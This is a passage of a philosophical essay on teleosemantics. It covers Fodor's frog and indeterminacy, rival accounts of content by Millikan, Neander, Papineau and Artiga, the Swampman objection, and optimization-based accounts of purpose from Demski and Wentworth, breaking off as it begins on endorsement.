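Two further points support the claim that this kind of correctness is truth. A signal can be correct by accident, as when its producer misfires but there happens to be food in the right place. And whether signals are correct explains whether those who act on them succeed, which is much of what people use the truth and falsity of beliefs to explain. Other critics, including Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, insist that real truth conditions require something more, but Mann and Pain complain that these critics do not specify what it is. Mann and Pain also suspect that the disagreement is partly verbal. Hutto and Myin use the same functions and matching rules in their own account of how simple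 creatures are directed at the world, which they call Ur-intentionality, but simply do not apply the word "true".

This is a good reply for simple signals, but it requires very little for something to be true or false. Even bee dances have truth conditions, so the reply will not satisfy anyone who expects a theory of truth conditions to explain what is special about beliefs.

The demand for intensionality is harder to dismiss as merely verbal. In Mann and Pain's example, Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and he is upset. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so if content is just truth conditions, Fred has learned nothing new. The traditional solution, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, is that Fred's two beliefs present the man in different ways, and that this difference is part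 of their content. Hutto and Myin argue that biological functions cannot supply this difference, because an explanation by selection holds however one describes the thing that selection responded to.

Mann and Pain concede that functions do not give Fred's two beliefs different contents, and deny that they have to. Fred has two separate inner states, which Millikan calls unicepts, for keeping track of one man. One is connected with the name "Twain" and with *Huckleberry Finn*, the other with the name "Clemens" and a face in the street. The newspaper activated the first and the grocer the second, and only the second is connected with Fred's affection for his neighbour. His two beliefs therefore have different effects despite having the same content, roughly as two copies of a letter have different effects if they go to different addresses. Mann and Pain thus give up the natural idea that what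 Fred came to believe explains why he became upset, which many philosophers would regard as a serious loss. But anyone who holds that the content of a belief is exhausted by what it refers to has to accept the same loss, whether or not they accept teleosemantics.

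## Whether function settles a single content

When a small dark object moves across a leopard frog's field of view, the frog's brain enters a certain state and the frog shoots out its tongue. Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts first described the mechanism, which has become the standard test case for teleosemantics. In the wild the object is often a fly, and the frog gets a meal. But a healthy frog will also snap at a passing air-gun pellet.

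The frog's brain state might mean that there is a fly there, that there is food there, or that there is a small, dark, moving thing there. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made a mistake if the state means either of the first two, but not if it means the third.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that function cannot decide between these contents. His argument runs roughly as follows.

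1. What the state represents depends on the function of the mechanism that produces or uses it.
2. The function of a mechanism is whatever selection favoured it for doing.
3. In the frog's habitat, all flies were small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things were flies.
4. If two properties always occur together, selection for responding to one is equally selection for responding to the other.
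5. So the function of the mechanism does not settle whether the state represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

If the flies were also always food, food is a third candidate for the content. One could choose one description of the function, but the content would then depend on the person who chose it. That person's thoughts already have content, so the account would be circular in the way teleosemantics was supposed to avoid.

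The third premise is false, as Fodor knew, but it is a simplifying assumption. The argument depends on the fourth premise, that selection is "extensional". A statement is extensional if replacing a description in it with any other that fits exactly the same things doesn't change whether the statement is true. "The frog swallowed a fly" is extensional, and Fodor claims that "selection favoured frogs for snapping at flies" is too.

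Selection can favour a trait for one property and not for another that always occurs with it. The standard reply to the opposite view, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "selected for" describes a cause. A trait is selected for a property only if that property helped cause the trait's success. This is why hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping.

Fodor later fell back on properties that necessarily occur together. Every three-sided closed figure has three angles, yet a person can think of a figure as three-sided without thinking of its angles. The encyclopedia's answer depends on whether the two properties have different effects. If they do, they can play different parts in a history of selection. Otherwise, one can reasonably say they are a single property, which a thinker represents in two ways. This seems adequate for a theory of what thoughts refer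 to, although another theory would have to explain how the two ways of thinking differ. Fodor went on to attack the notion of "selected for" itself, including its use in biology. Anyone who accepts that attack has to give up the claim that hearts are for pumping, so the attack is not an objection to teleosemantics in particular.

Some versions of the objection add *fly or pellet* to the list of candidate contents, although no pellet ever fed an ancestral frog. Artiga remarks in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that Fodor could as well have complained about *mosquito or flying pig*, and that every area of philosophy has trouble excluding artificial properties of this kind.

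### The problem that remains

The causal reply defeats Fodor's fourth premise but does not settle what the frog's state means. The frog found food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so smallness and darkness, unlike the thumping of the heart, contributed to the mechanism's success. The food contributed too, and selection favoured the mechanism for the whole sequence of responding to such things and getting food as a result.

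Karen Neander illustrates such a sequence with a population of antelopes whose haemoglobin changed shape. The new shape increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes move to higher ground. The richer summer pasture there improved their health and helped them escape predators and attract mates. All of these effects explain why the new shape spread. If a function is whatever explains the spread of a trait, they are all functions of the new haemoglobin. This version of the problem would arise even if the relevant properties didn't always occur together, for example if half of the small dark things in the frog's pond were drifting seeds.

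Neander calls contents near the perceptible end of such a sequence "low" and those near the beneficial end "high". *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) reports Manolo Martínez's observation that low content makes the state more likely to be true when it occurs, while high content makes a true state worth more to the frog. To use invented figures, if a frog snaps at 100 small, dark, moving things and 60 of them are food, a state that means *small, dark, moving thing* is true 100 times and is worth an average of 0.6 of a meal each time. A state that means *food* is true 60 times and is worth a whole meal each time. The frog eats 60 meals in either case. Selection acts on the meals, so the frog's success does not favour either reading, and a theory that does favour one needs a further principle.

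### Frog food

Millikan's principle ties a state's content to what its consumer needed to perform its function. Here the consumer is the system that controls the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. It fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue went, so the state means that there is frog food there. A frog that snaps at a pellet or any other inedible speck is therefore mistaken, even if its eyes are working well.

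The difficulty is that ancestral frogs also needed their food to be free of infection and no crow to be standing nearby. Neander makes the same point with male hoverflies, which chase females of their own species. A chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile and survived long enough to lay eggs that hatched into fertile offspring. Millikan's principle therefore seems to imply that a male misrepresents his target if he chases a healthy female that a bat is about to eat, though hardly anyone believes that his brain state represents what bats will do.

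Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of matching its states to such a condition only if the light reaching the eye carried information about it, and that nothing in the light shows that a fly is free of infection. According to Bergman, Martínez answers that visual systems can detect these conditions in the sense that Millikan needs. That seems right, because the sight of a small, dark, moving thing only makes food more likely, and it makes uninfected food more likely too. Millikan's reply also gives the state's producer a larger part in fixing content than her early work did, which brings her closer to the view she was opposing.

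Appealing to the consumer may also just raise the same choice again. The system that aims the tongue can be described as directing it towards food or towards small dark things, and both descriptions are true of its history. The encyclopedia suggests that Millikan's account relies more on her notion of a Normal condition than on the consumer. But an explanation of how ancestral frogs fed themselves could properly mention both that their prey was nutritious and that it was small enough to swallow.

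### Small, dark and moving

Neander's principle instead ties content to what the system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes and brain respond to a configuration of visible features, not to nutritional value. So on her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet is unlucky, but its representation is true.

She regards this as a merit. The frog's visual system is working as designed, and she finds it strange to call the result a misrepresentation. People often misrepresent things without any malfunction, but she attributes this to learning and inference, which can lead to a false conclusion by a sound method. A frog presumably makes no inferences about flies. This argument has some force, but it relies on a closer connection between falsehood and malfunction than Millikan accepts, since Millikan allows that a thing can fail to perform its function without being defective.

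Neander's theory still allows frogs to make mistakes. A state that is supposed to occur in response to something small, dark and moving would be false if something large and looming produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

She also relies on neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour, and especially on Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments with common toads. Ewert moved cardboard shapes around a toad in a glass container and counted how often it turned towards them. A narrow bar moving lengthwise, as a worm does, drew many turns, and a longer bar drew more. The same bar moving sideways drew few or none. Small squares also drew turns, but large ones made the toad duck or back away. Ewert also recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a visual centre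 in the midbrain, and found some whose firing rates for the different shapes followed much the same order as the number of turns. Toads with damage to the region just in front of the tectum treated almost anything that moved as prey.

These results show that *small, dark and moving* is too crude a description of what a toad responds to, since the bar is equally small and dark whichever way it moves. Neander uses them to argue that a state that helps to explain the toad's visual abilities should have shape and direction of movement as its content. Her reason is that a scientist cannot explain why the toad turns towards one bar and not the other by appealing to food, because both bars are cardboard, and has to appeal to those features instead.

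Millikan's defenders can accept all of Ewert's findings. The experiments identify the visible features that cause the toad's state, and everyone in this debate agrees that such features cause it. Ewert described the toads as recognising prey and called the lengthwise bar a worm, which could be shorthand for a configuration of features or a claim about what the configuration indicates to the toad. The experiments favour Neander only if one already agrees that the content of a perceptual state should be whatever explains how the system discriminates, rather than what the discrimination is for.

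Neander's view has its own difficulty with picking out the right cause. The pattern of light on the retina causes the frog's state more directly than the fly does, so a theory that prefers immediate causes seems to imply that the state represents light rather than the fly. Her clause about means and ends is supposed to prevent this, but several critics doubt that it works or that it fits the rest of her theory. Todd Ganson raises a separate problem about distance. Some visual cues are good evidence of an object's distance because they are statistically correlated with it, although the distance does not cause them. If a state can represent only properties that cause it, it is hard to see how a state produced by such cues could represent distance.

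### What desires add

Papineau argues in *Is Representation Rife?* that an appeal to useful effects is an incomplete reply to Fodor. The reply is that the frog's state means *fly* because catching flies is useful and catching specks of dirt is not. But catching a fly is useful to a frog only if the fly reaches its stomach, and a fly in the stomach is useful only if nutrients reach the blood. For selection, even the nutrients are useful only if the frog goes on to have offspring. Papineau calls this series of effects a "concertina". On this approach the frog's state might equally well mean *fly*, *stomach-filler*, *source of nutrients* or *reproduction enhancer*.

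Papineau thinks that creatures with beliefs and desires escape the problem. Their desires are for specific things, so ice cream satisfies a person's desire for ice cream whether or not it improves their health. Selection gave our ancestors desires for food, warmth and sex rather than a single desire for reproductive success, because they could not have worked out how to satisfy that one. On his account, a belief's content depends on the desires it serves, so it is specific too. He asks us to imagine a frog with beliefs and desires. If it snapped because it wanted to catch a fly, it would believe a fly was there, and a pellet would make that belief false. If it wanted nutrients, it would believe a source of nutrients was there, and either a pellet or a fly with no food value would make that belief false.

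This makes the determinacy of belief depend on the determinacy of desire. Desires have concertinas of effects too. Papineau relies on Neander's notion of a specific function to select one effect from each, but whether it succeeds is controversial. Beliefs raise a further problem because they guide action together. Someone who goes to the fridge for ice cream relies on beliefs about where the fridge is, what is in it, and their own ability to walk. The success of the trip therefore fixes at most what has to be true for all these beliefs together. Papineau suggests working out what a single belief contributes by comparing different sets of beliefs that include it.

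Real frogs probably don't have desires that are separate from their perceptual states in this way. In 1998 Papineau thought that the content of such simple states was indeterminate. In *Is Representation Rife?* he allows them content only relative to a larger system, so the same state has different contents relative to different systems. Presumably the pellet is then an error relative to the system that feeds the frog, but perhaps not relative to a system that only aims its tongue. By 2016 he held instead that the specific function of the frog's consumer is to catch flying insects, which would make the pellet an error without qualification. Bergman asks why the consumer's function isn't to catch flying insects that are not poisonous, since the frog has no other mechanism for avoiding poison. Papineau's earlier position seems easier to defend.

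### The property that explains the others

Artiga divides the problem in two. The first part is choosing between the steps on the causal path to the state, such as the insect and the light it reflects. The second is choosing between the properties of the insect, such as being small, being nutritious and being an insect. He thinks that Millikan's appeal to the consumer deals with the first part, because patterns of light have never provided food. For the second, he proposes an additional step, which is to list the properties that an explanation of the consumer's past success must include, and then ask which of them best explains why the others occur together.

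Artiga's main example is the dragonfly. Some of its neurons fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction through the right part of its visual field. When they fire, the dragonfly turns to intercept the target, and according to the studies he cites it catches its prey in about 95 per cent of cases. If we assume for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes, its success depended on targets that were mosquitoes and were also small, winged and nutritious. Being a mosquito explains why the target has the other three properties, whereas its size doesn't explain why it is nutritious, nor does its being nutritious explain why it has wings. On his account, the neurons therefore represent mosquitoes.

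Artiga states the comparison formally. Let P be the set of candidate properties, and let T be the set of ordered pairs from P in which the first property helps to explain the second. In the example, T contains ⟨mosquito, small⟩, ⟨mosquito, winged⟩ and ⟨mosquito, nutritious⟩. Other things being equal, the property that comes first in the most pairs provides the best explanation. Similarly, cystic fibrosis helps to explain both lung inflammation and male infertility, while neither of these explains the disease. The same method implies that honeybees collecting water to cool the hive represent water, because being water explains why what they collect is liquid and why its evaporation cools things.

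The idea develops an earlier proposal by Martínez, who identified the content with a natural kind, understood as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Artiga objects that not everything an animal can represent is such a cluster, and that redness, for example, probably is not. His own account allows redness as a content when it is the only candidate on the list.

Artiga's account says that toads snap at pellets and bits of cardboard because they falsely represent a fly, which is the answer many people expect. This does not obviously explain the behaviour better than Neander's account, which says that the toad snaps at a small moving thing because it represents a small moving thing. Counting pairs also requires a principled way of listing the properties, since one could divide smallness or nutritional value into several. Artiga treats explanatory relations as objective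 features of the world and allows standards other than counting, so this is perhaps a gap in the proposal and not a refutation.

Artiga's treatment of a realistic diet is more troubling. Dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito does not explain the presence of an aphid, so no single kind explains the rest of the list. Artiga therefore accepts that the state means something like *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper*, and so on, and he considers *bug* a good enough translation. But if the content is a list of the kinds that fed the dragonfly's ancestors, a dragonfly that catches a nourishing insect of a kind new to its habitat has made a mistake, just as it would by catching a lead pellet. It is hard to believe that these are errors of the same sort.

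### Determinate but wrong

Neander once pointed out that a theory on which every mental state means *today is Tuesday* would have no trouble with indeterminacy. A theory of content also has to assign plausible contents, and Pietroski argues that Millikan's does not. He objects that her principle selects the wrong content for the state that sends his imaginary, red-loving kimu uphill, namely *fewer snorf this way*.

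If the kimu's state in Pietroski's example represents the absence of snorf, a kimu that walks towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf has made an error, like the frog with the pellet on Millikan's account. If the state represents red, the kimu is right about the flag and merely unlucky. Most people find it much easier to accept that the kimu is unlucky than that the frog is. This may be because Pietroski says that the kimu enjoy the sight of red, which gives them a goal that the flag satisfies, while the frog example includes no such detail.

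Price's defence of Millikan doesn't explain why the kimu are eager to approach the flag. Artiga's additional step would not help either, because redness doesn't explain why a hilltop is free of snorf, so the step gives no reason to replace *fewer snorf* with *red*. Millikan can accept the odd result by distinguishing what causes a state from what it represents. But the kimu example shows that removing indeterminacy is not enough to make a theory's answers believable.

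### Whether the frog's state needs a single content

Bergman proposes to stop looking for a principle that would single out one of the candidate contents of the frog's representation. He compares the indeterminacy with vagueness. There may be no fact about exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but "bald" is still meaningful and some men clearly are bald. He argues for indeterminacy from a disagreement between Millikan and Neander. They differ about which answer a successful theory should give, as well as about how to reach it, and he thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer.

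The argument from disagreement is not very strong. Philosophers disagree about many things that have definite answers, and these philosophers also disagree about what attributions of content are for. The comparison with vagueness is more persuasive when one looks at the frog's possible mistakes. If an edible fly is in front of the frog, the frog's state is true on every serious reading. If brain damage makes the frog snap at its own leg, the state is false on every reading. The readings give different results only in cases like the pellet, just as different ways of making "bald" precise give different results only in borderline cases. The frog's state therefore still has conditions under which it is definitely wrong, which is what a representation requires. A defender has to give up the claim, which was never secure, that the pellet is a clear example of error in animals.

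The frog's behavior also does not seem to depend on the difference. It does not look more closely to check whether a speck is edible, or use flies and specks differently. A person can check whether a dark spot on the table is a fly by waving a hand at it, and will draw different conclusions from *it is a fly* and *it is a small dark thing*. Bergman argues that even a simple version of teleosemantics gives definite contents to states that take part in inference, and Papineau's point about desires supports the same conclusion in a different way. So it seems fair to describe the content of the frog's state as somewhat indeterminate, but such indeterminacy would be a defect in a theory of human belief.

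States that fall between the frog's and human beliefs are harder cases. Artiga worries that anyone who accepts indeterminacy in frogs will have to accept it in the many human brain states that are not beliefs and are not used in reasoning. For example, vision scientists describe certain cells in the visual cortex as edge detectors. If the content of these cells is no more determinate than that of the frog's, there may be no fact about whether they represent the edges of objects or only sharp changes in brightness, though much of vision science assumes there is.

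## Whether function requires a history

Participants in the debate about the frog assume that it has an evolutionary past and disagree about which part of that past gives its brain state a content. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary creature he introduced in 1987, has no such past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and appears to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell it from the original.

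Davidson thought that the replica would have no thoughts, because it had never learned a word or encountered any of the things it seemed to talk about. His own theory of content relied on a person's past but not on biological function. The story also supports an argument against teleosemantics, however:

1. On the selected-effects theory, functions come from a history of selection.
2. Swampman has no ancestors and, at first, has learned nothing, so none of his states has a function.
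3. If teleosemantics is true, a state without a function has no content, so Swampman has no beliefs.
4. But Swampman does have beliefs.
5. So either teleosemantics or the selected-effects theory is false.

Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this intuition must be stated carefully, because almost everyone agrees that some of his apparent thoughts are not what they seem. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, and he can't be right that he is going home to his wife, since she isn't his wife. The fourth premise is most plausible for simple thoughts about his surroundings. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends the historical view but admits that it would seem odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in.

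### Accepting the result

Ruth Millikan denies the fourth premise. In 1984, three years before Davidson, she described an accidental double and concluded that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. She defends this conclusion with two arguments in *On Swampkinds* (1996).

Millikan's first argument concerns what a science of psychology can be about. Humans resemble one another because their genes are copied from a common pool and selection keeps removing harmful variants, so one can learn about people in general by studying a few. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson because they have the same inner structure. Nothing connects him with humans as such, so no single empirical science covers both. He also belongs to no group that could supply a standard for him, so he is neither tall nor short, and his organs work neither properly nor improperly. Millikan writes that if his brain would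 make good soup, that is as much its function as thinking is. She infers that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore does not think. This last step assumes that thinking requires an organ with a proper function, so it will not persuade anyone who believes that a suitable present organization is enough for thought.

Millikan's second argument is harder to answer. Suppose that Swampman's present dispositions determine what his thoughts are about. He will sometimes apply a thought to the wrong thing. He may see Davidson's sister-in-law in the garden, take her for Davidson's wife and never find out. So we have to look beyond his actual uses of a thought to what he would do in other possible situations, and someone has to say which situations count. If they include a test site for mechanical rabbits, his "rabbit" thoughts will respond to machines, and if they include a planet where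 some other fruit looks just like an apple, his "apple" thoughts will respond to that fruit too. For a human, we can appeal to the conditions in which the species evolved or the person learned the concept, but Swampman has no such history. Millikan concludes that dispositions place no limits on reference. That seems too strong, but she is right that people who rely on dispositions rarely say which ones matter.

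Others try to weaken the intuition about Swampman. Christopher Boorse had claimed in 1976 that if a population of rabbits came together by accident, their parts would still have functions. Karen Neander replies that we habitually infer functions from the appearance of design, which is reliable in nature but misleads us about imaginary cases. Fred Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard produces a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. No one designed this gauge to do anything, so we would be wrong to call it broken, though we are tempted to. Dretske suggests that we should correct our intuition about Swampman in the same way.

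This is easier to accept about the gauge than about Swampman, because Swampman may be conscious. Many philosophers believe that a person's conscious experience depends only on their present physical state. If they are right, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red. But this seeming is about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teleosemanticist who accepts that Swampman is conscious must either deny that anything seems to him to be the case or hold that his seemings can't be true or false in the usual sense. Dretske avoids this choice by holding that consciousness depends on content, so on his view Swampman isn't conscious either.

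### The comparison with water

Papineau used to agree that a good theory of content could override the intuition that Swamppeople have beliefs. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, then asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau could not reply that killing them would be wrong because they are conscious, since most people accept the painless killing of cows, which are presumably conscious. Killing people is worse because they have plans and relationships, which require beliefs and desires.

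David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson raise a similar problem with a medical example. A patient can no longer form certain beliefs, so surgeons plan to replace part of the brain with a silicon implant. By mistake, they use an exact copy of the implant that formed overnight from passing molecules. If the copy restores everything the patient had lost, it would be absurd for the patient to complain that the copy had no history of selection.

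Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), answers both objections by comparing belief with water. We ordinarily pick out water by its role as the colourless, tasteless, drinkable liquid around us, and chemists discovered that H₂O fills this role. In some imaginary world a different substance, XYZ, might fill it, and a traveller dying of thirst there would still drink XYZ. This does not count against chemistry, which concerns the actual world. Similarly, we pick out beliefs by their usual causes and effects, and Papineau claims only that states with a history of selection fill this role in the actual world. We may care about Swampman because he has something that fills the role, even if something else fills it in us.

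On this view, whether Swampman "has beliefs" is a fairly minor question about language. The answer is no if "belief" always refers to the kind of state that fills the role in our world, and yes if it refers to whatever fills the role in the world under discussion. Papineau thinks teleosemantics is compatible with either answer. This defends the theory against the Swampman objection but weakens its strict claim about belief. If "belief" can apply to a state without a history, then all actual beliefs have functions, but a state doesn't need a function to be a belief.

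The reply also depends on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau accepts that if there were plenty of real Swamppeople, teleosemantics would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore offers an argument similar to the original Swampman argument but meant to work without an imaginary creature.

Peter Schulte objects to the comparison with water. In the actual world, water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but covering the Earth is not its nature. Being H₂O is its nature because this explains how water behaves. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain in the same way how a belief behaves. Swampman's states behave exactly as Davidson's do, presumably because they have the same physical structure.

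In 2022 Papineau replied that the nature of a kind must explain why certain features occur together across its members, not how each member comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large mouths or beaks, and the ability to swoop. Selection for catching insects in flight produced this combination independently several times. Systems of representation also have features in common. They have a range of states for a range of circumstances, recognise the same thing under varied conditions, and adjust through conditioning. These systems also evolved many times, so Papineau concludes that their common history of selection makes them representational.

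This answers Schulte's claim that only present structure could explain the shared features. It is less clear that it excludes Swampman, who has all the features, though they occur together in him by accident. Papineau holds that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it for that life, but this is hard to believe of a bat that came into existence by accident and catches and eats flies.

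He also concedes that history may add little to understanding how representation works now. According to success semantics, one alternative he describes, a belief is true in the circumstances where the actions it prompts would satisfy the thinker's desires. A desire is satisfied by the outcome that usually results from it and ends it. This theory applies to Swampman immediately. But it relies on what usually happens, and some things, such as sperm, rarely achieve what they are for.

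### Swampman an hour later

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post of November 2025, Abram Demski suggests that Swampman's thoughts may be meaningless when he first appears but acquire meaning as he looks around and thinks about his situation. If he takes a log for an alligator and then looks again, his brain adjusts a state to fit the log. Because his brain is now acting as the optimizer, his thoughts soon have a real history of optimization. Davidson also allowed that an accidental creature could come to think after it had time to acquire a causal history.

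Demski says this reply is not available to typical teleosemantic theories, which he takes to derive all functions from evolution. But Dretske and Justin Garson allow that learning can confer functions, so they could make much the same reply. Millikan would presumably object that Swampman's learning mechanisms have no function themselves, so they cannot confer functions on what they produce.

If the reply works, Swampman's states acquire content gradually. The states he uses to get around the swamp would acquire it first, and those that seem to be about distant places might not acquire it until he visited them. His first impression of the wet ground would still have no content, even though it might be physically identical to an impression an hour later that did. People who find the original result incredible may therefore find this one only a little better.

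Demski also suggests, not very seriously, that the person who invented the thought experiment is the optimizer. A commenter on his post develops the idea by imagining that we choose at random among all the accidental creatures that look human and speak English. Almost all of them would report nonsense as their memories, so a storyteller who insists on one with coherent memories has selected for accuracy. But describing such a creature does not create it, and nobody within the story selected anything.

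### Historical and structural optimization

Demski's version of teleosemantics bases meaning on optimization for accuracy. He at first thought it would count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful from the moment Swampman appears, because we can predict those thoughts well by expecting them to fit the world, just as we predict a chess grandmaster's moves by expecting them to be good. James Diacoumis objected that Swampman hasn't been through any process of optimization, so his thoughts haven't been optimized for anything.

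In response, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if an optimization process actually produced it. It is structurally optimized if it has the kind of structure such a process would produce, whatever its real origin. A person's thoughts are optimized in both senses, while Swampman's first thoughts are optimized only structurally.

Both senses of optimization have unwelcome consequences. Gas molecules pass through so many arrangements, and the universe contains so much gas, that somewhere, at some time, a patch of it may form the characters "1+1=2". No process shaped the patch to fit the facts of arithmetic. Neither the pattern nor Swampman's first thoughts have meaning if meaning requires historical optimization, but both do if structural optimization is enough.

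Demski thinks a structural theory probably can't exclude the gas on the grounds that anyone who expected gas to produce true sentences would nearly always be disappointed. He argues that we need to be able to judge individual things, and that the hypothesis that this particular patch of gas was optimized to state a truth predicts it very well. He isn't sure, though, since we may need to consider an object in its context. He regards the choice between the two senses as open and sees a reasonable case for each. If he had to choose the historical sense, he would be mostly content to deny that Swampman's thoughts refer to anything, because the scenario depends on a miracle.

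Diacoumis argues that anyone who chooses the structural sense has abandoned teleosemantics. The theory's distinctive claim was that a state has its content because of a history of optimization, whereas on the structural view history is at most the usual cause of the right structure. Demski concedes that this probably describes the tradition accurately, but says he keeps the part of the theory he cares about. The disagreement is partly about what to call teleosemantics, but the tradition also used history to explain how a thing can have a function it cannot perform, and a structural theory needs another explanation.

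Diacoumis keeps the producers and consumers of Millikan's theory but doesn't require them to have a history of selection. On his view, the frog's state has its content because it plays the right causal role between the visual system and the system that aims the tongue, whether or not selection shaped those systems. Swampman has thoughts because he has a complete set of producers and consumers. The gas has no mechanism that produces the characters for something else to use, so it has no thoughts, and any meaning a passer-by finds in "1+1=2" comes from the passer-by.

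This gives the answers most people want in both cases. Diacoumis admits that it may leave a state's content underdetermined, because several mechanisms might use the same state in different ways, and history is no longer available to identify the one that matters. The proposal also faces Millikan's question about dispositions. A damaged visual system produces its states in response to the wrong things, and without a history, something else has to make them the wrong things.

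### Whether purposes must start somewhere

If every purpose comes from an earlier process of optimization, all intentionality may seem to be derived, like a road sign's, and to lead to an infinite regress. Demski thinks historical theories should stop the regress by giving original intentionality to natural selection alone. He is therefore baffled that Neander, in her book *A Mark of the Mental*, attributes it to humans. He suspects that the distinction between original and derived intentionality is a mistake that comes from wanting human goals to be somehow superior to the purpose of a hammer. He thinks one advantage of the structural option is that purposes can arise by small steps, with no need for a first one.

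But the regress arises only if natural selection is itself about something, and selection has no mind. Human thoughts can therefore get their content from selection and still have original intentionality, as Neander holds.

Another comment on Demski's post says the subject is so confusing because philosophers have often failed to distinguish original intentionality from intrinsic intentionality, which is aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A road sign has neither kind, but a belief can arguably have the intrinsic kind without the original kind. Suppose that the surgeons in Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's story use the implant they designed instead of its accidental copy. The resulting belief owes its content partly to the designers' intentions, so its intentionality is arguably not original. But once the implant is working, the belief needs no one to interpret it.

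### Dennett's intentional stance

Demski's comparison with the grandmaster comes from Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. We can predict that a good chess program will protect its queen without knowing anything about its circuits. The method works equally well for Swampman, because his history makes no difference to what he does next.

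In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a participant named Steve reads Dennett as denying that there are deep facts about what things are for. When the ancestors of birds began to use their forelimbs for gliding as well as for other things, there was no precise moment when the limbs became *for* gliding. But at some stage an observer could predict more about the animals by assuming that they glided. On this reading, there are no deep facts about mental content either.

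Ramana wants function to be a fact about the thing itself. He thinks that a heart formed by accident in a swamp has the function of pumping, and that evolution explains only how something so improbable came to exist. Similarly, he thinks a hammer has the function of driving nails whatever anyone intends, and had the function of stopping doors before anyone used it for that. Most people would say that a hammer is for driving nails and merely happens to be able to stop a door. Demski, commenting on the dialogue, insists that a hammer is not a doorstop. Ramana's view seems to lose the difference between what a thing is for and what it can do, a difficulty it shares with Cummins's account of functions.

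### Purpose as compression

John, who is the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers a more exact test. It uses the idea that the simplest description of some data is the shortest computer program that generates them. Sometimes the shortest program has the form

argmax_x objective(x), subject to constraints(x),

which means that it searches the permitted options and outputs the one that scores highest on some objective. If a program of this form needs far fewer bits than any program of another form, Wentworth counts the data as well modelled as having been optimized for that objective.

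The test grew out of a discussion in which Steve imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. He doubts that the pieces are *supposed* to fit together, except in the sense that he intends them to. Wentworth replies that the purpose belongs to the pile, not to the separate pieces. Describing the pile by the shape of every piece takes a very long list. A program that uses an argmax to search for shapes that fill a sphere can leave out much of that list. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest program without an argmax takes 1,000 bits and the shortest program with one takes 900. Under a common convention in this field, each additional bit halves a program's initial probability, so the second program starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the first.

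If the same pieces happen to wash up together in a loose pile, the calculation is unchanged. Wentworth accepts that any account based on the thing itself must then give the accidental pile the same purpose. Purpose is also a matter of degree on this account. If the sea spreads the pieces along the beach, a program has to specify where each piece is among the other wood, and the saving shrinks until the pieces are no different from random debris.

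Ramana and colleagues also consider a neural network trained to play the board game Go. One way to describe the network is to list its huge number of numerical weights. A shorter way is to specify its size and training objective, and let the recipient repeat the training. This does not recover the exact weights, because training starts from random numbers, so the message needs a second part to correct the differences. Wentworth expects this second part to look random and resist further compression. Steve thinks the whole message is still plausibly shorter than the list, though no one in the dialogue calculates this.

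A rock is also easier to describe than a random scatter of atoms, but it has no purpose, so a simple description is not enough to show purpose. Steve worries that the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe may give the shortest description of everything. Wentworth answers that we should measure the description's length given what we already know. Physics can already be written as minimizing a quantity called action, so the test is whether an additional argmax, meaning a choice of the option that maximizes something, makes the description shorter. He also allows for imperfect optimization, since real processes seldom find the best option.

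The last point allows the account to accommodate some malfunction. A heart with a torn valve may still have a shorter description as a good pump with one defect than as an arrangement of tissue with no purpose. In that case, it can have the function of pumping even if it pumps badly or not at all. But if a heart were so deformed that describing it as a pump no longer shortened the description, it would not have that function. On the selected-effects theory, it would still have the function but be very bad at it.

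Wentworth's test also gives a more plausible result for the gas than one might expect. A program can print the five characters "1+1=2" directly in a few dozen bits, so a program that searches for true sentences would probably be no shorter. An accurate textbook that formed by chance in space dust would probably pass the test, because its many true statements would be easier to generate from the facts they describe. This account therefore reduces the drawback of the structural option somewhat but doesn't remove it.

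The test identifies what a thing is optimized for, which is not specific enough to determine content. It may show that Swampman's brain is well modelled as optimized to make its states match the world. But his memories fit Davidson's life very closely and his own hardly at all. If the best fit determines content, his memories are about Davidson's childhood, which Swampman had no contact with.

### Endorsement

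Demski has tried to give a mathematical account of what it is for one agent to regard another as having beliefs. He calls the relation endorsement. Let P1 be Alice's probabilities and P2 Bob's. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if

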